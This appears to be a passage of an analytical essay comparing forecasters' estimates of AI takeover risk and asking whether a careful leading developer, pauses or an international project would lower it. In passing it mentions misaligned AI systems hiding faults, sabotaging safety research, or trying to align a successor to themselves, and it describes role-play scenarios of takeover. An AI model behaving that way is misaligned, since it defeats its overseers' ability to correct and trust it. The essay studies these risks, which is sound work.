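Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The odds rise from 0.075 to 3, or about 40-fold. In the earlier formula, that equals 3.7 units of effort, nearly twice the distance between the careful developer and the careless one. If alignment were hopeless or trivial, the choice of plan would make little difference to the risk, so he must think a problem of middling difficulty is most likely.

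He thinks the risk depends on effort, as his remark that it is "very elastic" to how hard people try also suggests. He supports the direction of the change by describing what each plan would allow people to do, but the size of the change is his own judgement.

The developer's level of care explains only part of the 40-fold change. Plans C, D and E have the same outside conditions, with no serious help from government, and differ in how much the company cares. The step from D to C is the clearest comparison in any of these estimates between a leading company willing to use its lead for safety and one that isn't. From C to B to A, the company's attitude matters less and outside action provides more time. How the 40-fold change divides between care and outside help therefore depends on the risk under Plan C. The table uses four illustrative values for that risk, which are not Greenblatt's own.

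| Supposed risk under Plan C | Change in odds from the company's care (E to C) | Change in odds from outside help (C to A) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 20% | 12-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 32% | 6-fold | 6-fold |
| 50% | 3-fold | 13-fold |

Below about 32%, the company's own care does more than everything governments add afterwards, and E3 has strong support. Above that, lead time and government action do more than the company's care, and the case for a common rule is stronger than the case for a particular leader. The dividing line is 41% when measured in percentage points, because what counts as half depends on the scale.

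Greenblatt concludes that people should put most of their work into advancing Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. This would make sense if developers' care greatly affects the risk. It would also make sense if care has only a small effect but he thinks governments are unlikely to deliver Plan A or B, because the value of working towards a plan depends on both how likely it is to happen and how much it would help.

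The ladder has the same problem as the imaginary deal described above. Each rung is a whole world, with its own politics and probably its own history of incidents. If strong international cooperation arrives only after a bad scare, Plan A worlds are disproportionately ones where alignment has turned out to be hard, and 7% understates how much cooperation would achieve. It could instead overstate the effect if the kind of evidence that persuades governments also helps researchers see what to fix.

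The talk *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it* shows how much people's judgment of such figures can depend on whom they talk to. The speaker had come to think of a 10–20% chance of AI takeover as fairly low, partly because their own estimate had once been much higher and partly because they spent so much time arguing with people whose estimates were still higher. Conversations with Greenblatt and with Beth Barnes, who works on safety standards for AI companies, led the speaker to call that risk "objectively terrible". A plan can be much better than a race and still leave a risk that no other industry would accept.

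### A year under a rule

The 75% figure in Gan's race model comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (5 August 2026), which describes a possible US law. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would set a maximum. A company would stay under the maximum by making a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its plans are safe enough.

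As an example, the group supposed that takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, and that the assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during it at 75%. With safety cases, they expect that chance to be about 40%, with America still ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty.

Greenblatt also estimates 75%, but this doesn't confirm the AI Futures Project's figure because the two assume different conditions. Greenblatt's estimate is for a world with almost no safety effort. The AI Futures Project's is for a race at full speed, and Gan assumes that racing developers use 5% of their computing power for safety.

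The group translates its 40% into an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each company, assuming three leading companies. The total risk depends heavily on how long the period lasts. If each company ran an independent 1% risk every month and any failure were fatal, the total would reach 40% after about 17 months, which is close to the length of the period at full speed. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, so a slowdown might stretch the period to 30 months. At 1% a month the total would then be about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require each company to stay below 0.6% a month. The group calls even 1% enormously high and compares it with the American aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failures, one in a billion for each hour of flight.

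The estimated fall from 75% to 40% combines the effects of giving companies longer to work and of a rule that rewards them for behaving differently. A company could lower its assessed risk by keeping a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, by paying for monitoring, or by withdrawing a model that it has caught trying to align its successor to itself. The example gives no separate figure for a year's delay without these changes. Gan nevertheless uses the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research, which he calls a modelling assumption. If part of the fall came from better conduct, a month of waiting lowers risk by less than he calculates.

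Someone would have to produce the estimates, and the group concedes that companies would press these assessors to find their AI safe, that a hostile government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked, and that the assessors would need to give accurate numbers that nobody could check afterwards. METR already publishes a risk report based on companies' internal information, but it contains no such estimates.

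### A decade under Plan A

The same group has a more ambitious proposal, which it also calls Plan A. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a verified agreement between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. He gave this estimate in 80,000 Hours' podcast *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded on 27 and 28 July 2026. He thinks that losing control of AI is more likely than not if the present race continues. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

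Those three figures imply a world estimate that isn't in the summary. If every other future carried at least a 50% risk, the total would be at least 43% to 48%. It would be somewhat lower if some of those futures included a partial slowdown. The phrase "nearly half" alone leaves out Kokotajlo's view that a good plan could reduce the risk to 15%.

He gives several reasons for this dependence on time. Since a misaligned system may hide its faults, developers can't simply test, fix and repeat. There will be new designs and many training runs before superintelligence, and he expects developers to have to stop and redo work several times. Aligned systems may also cost more to build or run, a "safety tax" he compares to the price of seat belts and airbags. He thinks it is probably impossible to align a superintelligence while moving as fast as possible. Asked whether a few months might be enough,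 he said the work would probably take more than a year.

He holds a middle position on difficulty. He thinks that people can probably solve alignment if they carry out Plan A really well, but that on the present course "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

He can draw on about 100 role-playing exercises in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems. Roughly ten began with America and China already interested in a deal, and those went much better on average. But the person playing the AI decides whether it is aligned, and some of the ordinary exercises turned out fine because that player had decided it was. The games can suggest how people would behave under pressure, which is useful for E2, but they can't show how difficult alignment is, because the answer is assumed from the start.

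#### Whether speed or knowledge matters more

Kokotajlo's group worries that computing power would keep growing while the agreement lasted, so if the agreement collapsed, the resumed race might have ten or a hundred times as much and go correspondingly faster. Plan A therefore provides for destroying the new data centres if the agreement fails.

An objection to this part of the plan is that it assumes speed is a major cause of the danger. The risk may depend more on how much developers know about alignment when the final race begins. If they learn steadily during the agreement, each extra year makes the eventual race faster but leaves them better prepared. A breakdown after five years would be worse than no deal only if the added speed did more harm than five years of research did good, and nobody has measured either effect.

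The exercises offer a little evidence for the objection. In one, governments severely limited computing power without requiring openness about research. Few people could work with advanced systems, and alignment made little progress over several years. Then a new American administration removed the limits, development raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice. He doubts that a decade of research by humans alone would be enough. He hopes people can develop trustworthy AI researchers of human ability and have a vast number of them work on the problem at high speed. His 15% therefore depends as much on how people use the ten years as on having them.

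Someone who thinks the problem is harder will doubt that ten years could produce the necessary knowledge. Another commenter on the announcement suggested that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the Ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and would prefer to use a long halt to raise human intelligence. On that view, a decade would achieve much less, and the risk estimate under Plan A would be far above 15%.

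Forecasters condition effort estimates on years, months and shares of computing power because these are easy to specify, but these quantities are only stand-ins for what developers learn and whether they act on it. Two developers with the same nine-month lead could learn very different amounts from it, and an estimate that specifies only the nine months averages over that difference.

### The condition nobody varies

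Putting the conditional estimates side by side shows how strongly each forecaster thinks circumstances affect the risk.

| Estimate | Safer condition | More dangerous condition | Change in odds | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI catastrophe by 2100 | Slow progress, 2% | Rapid progress, 10% | 5-fold | 8 |
| AI Futures Project, worked example | Safety cases, 40% | Full speed, 75% | 4.5-fold | 35 |
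| 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's view | Plan A, 15% | Present race, over 50% | Over 5.7-fold | Over 35 |
| Greenblatt, takeover | Plan A, 7% | Plan E, 75% | 40-fold | 68 |

The first three changes in odds are similar, although the experts' figures are far lower than those in the other two pairs. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the events and conditions differ. Greenblatt's change is much larger, partly because his scale runs from almost no effort to the most anyone could plausibly hope for, while the others cover only part of that range.

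Kokotajlo's comparison also mixes two events, because a total catastrophe under Plan A could include disasters other than losing control of AI. He also worries about a small group seizing power, and in one exercise an American president used aligned AIs to become dictator. His 15% may therefore be too high as an estimate of takeover risk in Greenblatt's sense, and the two men's views of that risk under Plan A may be closer than 15% and 7%.

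Every row changes the speed of progress, the rules or the time available, so none isolates the effect of which company is ahead. Testing E3 would take two risk estimates for the same year, rules and lead, one with Anthropic ahead and the other with xAI ahead. The closest substitute is Greenblatt's step from Plan D to Plan C, which compares a willing company with an unwilling one but names neither.

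## Whether a careful leader would make others safer

No forecaster has published risk estimates for two worlds that differ only in which developer leads, so the case for a careful leader rests on argument. Even if care lowers the risk of alignment failure and some developers are more careful than others, it doesn't follow that the world should concentrate development on the most careful one. That developer would have to reach the front by itself, or somebody would have to identify it and put it there. It would need enough lead time to act carefully. Its rivals would also have to become safer or stop, because one careless rival can still cause a disaster if nothing contains its system.

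### Whether the careful developer would be in front

The safety tax puts careful developers at a disadvantage in an open race. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and does safety work that slows its progress by a fifth, while its rival does none. The rival gains 0.2 months every month and catches up after 30 months. If the safety work halves the leader's speed, the rival catches up in a year. A careful developer that starts level with its rival falls behind immediately. Unless something offsets the tax, the developers that do the least safety work will tend to end up with the most powerful systems.

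So far something has offset the safety tax. The three companies with the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index also lead the field. Dubach reports in *Two Anthropics* that investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, so its reputation for caution has hardly kept it from raising money. Rich companies can afford more safety and capability research, and customers like models that follow instructions. But this may only mean that the tax has been low. It would rise if a developer had to do safety work that customers never notice, such as studying a finished system for six months before selling it.

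Anthropic competes at the frontier despite its fears about AI. The company calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a commenter on an online forum. It thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. Dubach adds that frontier status lets Anthropic publish its practices and hire the best alignment researchers. Critics reply that a new competitor speeds up everyone else, whatever its intentions.

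The bet depends partly on how often the careful company finishes first. Suppose that only the leader's result counts and that, without the careful company, the leader would fail 50% of the time. When the careful company enters, the race speeds up and the other developers' risk rises to 60%, while its own risk is 30%. Its entry then makes the world safer only if it finishes first more than one time in three. If it finishes first less often than that, its entry makes things worse, unless its published practices also make the winner more careful.

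Governments could choose the leader themselves. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Nine founding countries would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban large training runs outside the project. Choosing a company would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to block any choice but not to make one alone.

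The draft requires extensive testing for loss of control, but it does not tell members to pick the most careful company. They might prefer the one with the strongest model, or one that promised to create jobs in their countries. Making safety grades a condition of the contract would help only if the grades measured the right things, because companies would work hardest on whatever the graders could see.

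### What a single Western project would change

Merging the developers avoids having to choose between companies, but someone must still decide who runs the merged project and how cautious it should be. Forethought tentatively concluded that a single Western project would be a bad idea, and found its effects on racing and security unclear.

The main hope is that a merged project would pool computing power, pull further ahead of China and then be able to slow down. Speeding up early could therefore reduce racing later. But a large project may be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several smaller ones. China might also speed up, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the merger stretched a four-month lead to ten months and China's response then cut it by five, the project would have gained only one month.

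A lead also disappears if a rival steals the leader's model. Merging separate projects into one would leave fewer security systems to defend, and the merged project could draw on the government's best protection. But it would be a more tempting target, and attackers might strike before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it could also have more staff and buildings for a spy to exploit. China has the skill and motive to keep trying, so a merger may do little to protect the lead over China, which matters most in this argument.

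A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would have no Western rivals with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no competitive reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the government. Forethought worries that a small group could secretly make the project's AI loyal to them and use it to seize control. Kouteiheika similarly fears that the rich and powerful will keep the technology to themselves.

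Rules could limit this, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models or by restricting its political lobbying. But a powerful project could drop such rules, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses its customers to a competitor.

Forethought expects a merger to have these drawbacks while doing little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It thinks a merger would probably intensify the race with China, and that regulation could curb the worst racing between separate Western projects anyway. The second point looks weaker than it did when the note came out in 2024, because the White House Accord sets no limit on speed. If there is still no such regulation, a merger looks better compared with keeping the projects separate.

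Forethought tentatively favours an international project, mainly because it would give developers a short monopoly without leaving any one country in control of superintelligence. Each founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres and hold part of the encrypted model. The author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. If they do, the monopoly's main benefit shrinks while the danger of concentrated power remains.

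### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

A developer may race because it believes it is safer than its rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds this belief in the public statements of three company leaders. Amodei wanted Anthropic at the frontier so that it could influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that American-led AGI was the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

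Altman's argument fits the pattern poorly because it is more about who controls AI than about whether it is aligned. Musk's case shows how far a founder's opinion can differ from an outsider's, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F.

The paper calls the resulting problem the *Saviour's Trap*. Two developers compete to deploy AGI first, and the loser gets no share of the prize. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, and D the harm that a catastrophe would do to each developer. One of them believes that its own system would be aligned with probability p and its rival's with probability q. By its own estimate, going first instead of second gains it

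pV − I + D(p − q)

The term D(p − q) is the *saviour premium*, the harm the developer expects to prevent by keeping a less careful rival from going first. If the developer thinks both systems are equally safe, the premium is zero and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on its decision. If it thinks its own system is safer, a larger catastrophe gives it a stronger reason to go first.

Suppose the cost is 1 and the developer thinks it has an 80% chance of achieving alignment. If it thinks its rival has the same chance, it deploys first only when the prize is worth at least 1.25. If it thinks its rival has a 50% chance and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 2, a prize of 0.5 is enough. If the rival's chance is still 50% but the loss would be 10, the developer would deploy first even if the prize were worthless. So when a developer trusts itself more than its rival, a greater fear of catastrophe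 gives it a stronger reason to hurry.

Hurrying to get ahead of a careless rival is reasonable if the developer is right that it is safer, because a safer developer lowers the risk by taking the careless one's place. But each developer can believe it is the safer one, and at most one of them can be right. Hurrying also leaves the careful developer less time for the work that would have made it safer.

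In the paper's model, the chance of alignment after t months of safety research is 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is how fast the developer learns. Suppose the careful developer learns at 0.10 a month and its rival at 0.05. After a year of research, their chances are 70% and 45%. If the careful developer deploys after six months to be sure of going first, its chance is also 45%, so its care has not made others safer than if the rival had deployed after a year. If it is wrong about its speed and learns no faster than its rival, its chance after six months is 26%.

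The model has only two players and a single decision to deploy, and it takes the developers' beliefs as given. It cannot show how often companies act on such beliefs, and a leader who claims to be racing for safety may be racing for money. It does help sort possible remedies. Splitting the prize equally would remove the race between developers that trust each other's safety work, but would leave the saviour premium in place.

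The paper's other remedy suits this problem better. Developers would put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, so acting on a mistaken belief in their own safety would cost them money. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives a reason to want outside judgement. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their systems can do but much less about whether they are safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety.

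### What a careful leader could do with its lead

Some safety work may be possible only when a system is nearly finished. Bostrom imagines that designing and testing the controls takes six months after the rest of the system works. In a close race, a team that did this work would lose its lead to a less careful one. More competitors make this worse. If each of ten rivals had an independent 10% chance of being willing to continue without safeguards, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would do so.

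Harder alignment makes lead time more valuable, up to a point. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first AGI developers to run into many alignment problems that force them to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of the system, which would add significantly to development time. The table shows what happens to the leader's system depending on how much time alignment adds. It assumes that a careful leader will use its whole lead if necessary, can tell when the alignment work is finished, and won't deploy a system before then.

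| Extra months that alignment takes | Careful leader, 3 months ahead | Careful leader, 12 months ahead | Careless leader, 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| 2 | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned |
| 9 | Overtaken | Aligned | Misaligned |
| 24 | Overtaken | Overtaken | Misaligned |

If alignment takes no extra time, it doesn't matter who leads. If it takes two months, the outcome depends on whether the leader is careful, and if it takes nine, the leader needs both care and a long lead. Difficulty makes the choice of leader nearly irrelevant only in the bottom row, because a careful leader can refuse to build but can't stop its rivals. D4, the claim that concentration helps little, is therefore true only if alignment takes either almost no extra time or longer than any lead a developer could get.

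If every delay from zero to 24 months were equally likely, a careful leader would have a 12.5% chance of finishing in time with a three-month lead and a 50% chance with a one-year lead. The four-month lead that closed American models have over open-weight ones would give about a 17% chance. American companies' leads over one another are even shorter.

A real company would probably do worse than the careful leader in the table. A company might be between one and twelve months ahead, with executives willing to accept a delay of several months to lower the risk of a takeover. Those executives would still be inclined to press on, and might accept a large risk rather than lose. They would also need to save some of the lead, because they would have to make the next system safe too while rivals caught up. Such a company could reduce the risk of losing control and still be more likely than not to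 lose it.

The timing of the pause matters as well as its length. Forethought wants most of the extra time to come once AI systems can do research, because far more safety work will then get done each month. It thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable at that stage. If AI systems made safety work three times as fast, a six-month pause then would allow as much of it as 18 months now.

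But the AI systems doing the safety research might be misaligned. According to a Forethought paper, people could control systems of roughly human ability, or simply pay them. A company that doubts that either would work should pause earlier and accept slower research, since a pause does little good if the systems sabotage the safety work.

The leader can also use its months of lead to gain more time. It could show governments evidence of the danger, or have its AI systems design ways to check that other countries are keeping an agreement. It could even stop for good, let its rivals overtake it and offer them everything it has learned about safety. Stopping would show that the company took the danger seriously, but few chief executives would choose it, and the new leader might ignore the advice.

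### Passing the solution on

An alignment method could be hard to find but easy to use. Yudkowsky gives the example of the sigmoid activation function's replacement, which took decades to find but is trivial to use. If alignment has a solution like that, one developer's success could make the problem easy for everyone.

In the earlier formula, the careful and the careless developer both almost certainly fail on the hard problem. If somebody publishes a method that turns it into the easy problem, the careless developer's risk falls to 1.8%, far below the careful developer's risk without the method. So who leads can matter a great deal even when the problem is hard, if one leader would look for the method and share it and another would not.

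This argument favours a careful leader, but not necessarily fewer developers. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of finding the method, at least one would find it 41% of the time. A merged project would need a 41% chance to do as well. Pooling staff and computing power might achieve that if the method takes a lot of labour, but perhaps not if it takes an unusual idea. The extra developers help only if those who fail don't deploy their systems first.

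A careful developer might also keep its safety methods to itself. Bostrom thinks that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. That condition is hard to meet when a technique also improves the product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Publishing such a technique would also help the company's competitors commercially. Someone choosing a leader would therefore want one that is willing to share as well as careful.

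Bostrom is much more wary of openness about code and scientific findings. If everyone has the same algorithms, more developers can reach the frontier and nobody has a lead to use for safety work. In Gan's model, sharing capability findings slows the race instead. The two disagree mainly about who is racing. Gan's developers are identical and would all slow down if speed no longer benefited them, while Bostrom expects a large group to include at least one team that would go ahead without safeguards.

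Sharing a method can also spread its faults. Bostrom points out that developers that work from the same code may produce systems with the same flaw. Rivals would need to test the method independently, which is harder if the leader is the only developer with systems powerful enough to test it on.

Rivals may also refuse a method that slows their systems too much. Bostrom's example is a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If the computing power that developers can effectively use grew tenfold a year, the safe system would set its user back two years. A safe system that ran at half speed would set its user back 3.6 months, which is most of a four-month lead. A leader might accept that delay for a while, but a rival trying to catch up probably would not.

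If the alignment method adds little burden, many developers can run aligned systems and no single one has to dominate. If the burden stays large, the leader could use the method and still try to outrun its rivals, but it might lose. It could ask governments to bar other developers, or to make everyone use the method. It could also stop its rivals itself, through hacking or sabotage, which other countries might reasonably treat as an attempt to seize power. Bostrom hopes that a leader far enough ahead could use the time to arrange worldwide coordination against unsafe systems. Of these options, requiring everyone to use the method looks the least likely to leave one developer in charge.

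Chen and colleagues' AI agents used few resources to find fixes for ten known failures, and the fixes seem to take few resources to use. Nobody knows whether the same will be true of fixes for faults that a system hides. The table shows what concentration would do in each case.

| | Cheap to use | Costly to use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to find** | Concentration does little to lower the risk, because almost every developer will use the method anyway. The danger of concentrated power remains. | Concentration helps if the leader is careful and far enough ahead to pay the tax. A common rule could make everyone pay it without anyone having to choose a leader. |
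| **Hard to find** | A careful leader with a long lead has time to search, and can protect everyone by sharing what it finds. Having fewer developers may mean fewer independent attempts. | Concentration could lower the risk most here, but only with a careful leader, a long lead and some way to stop or bind its rivals. The leader would also gain the most power. |
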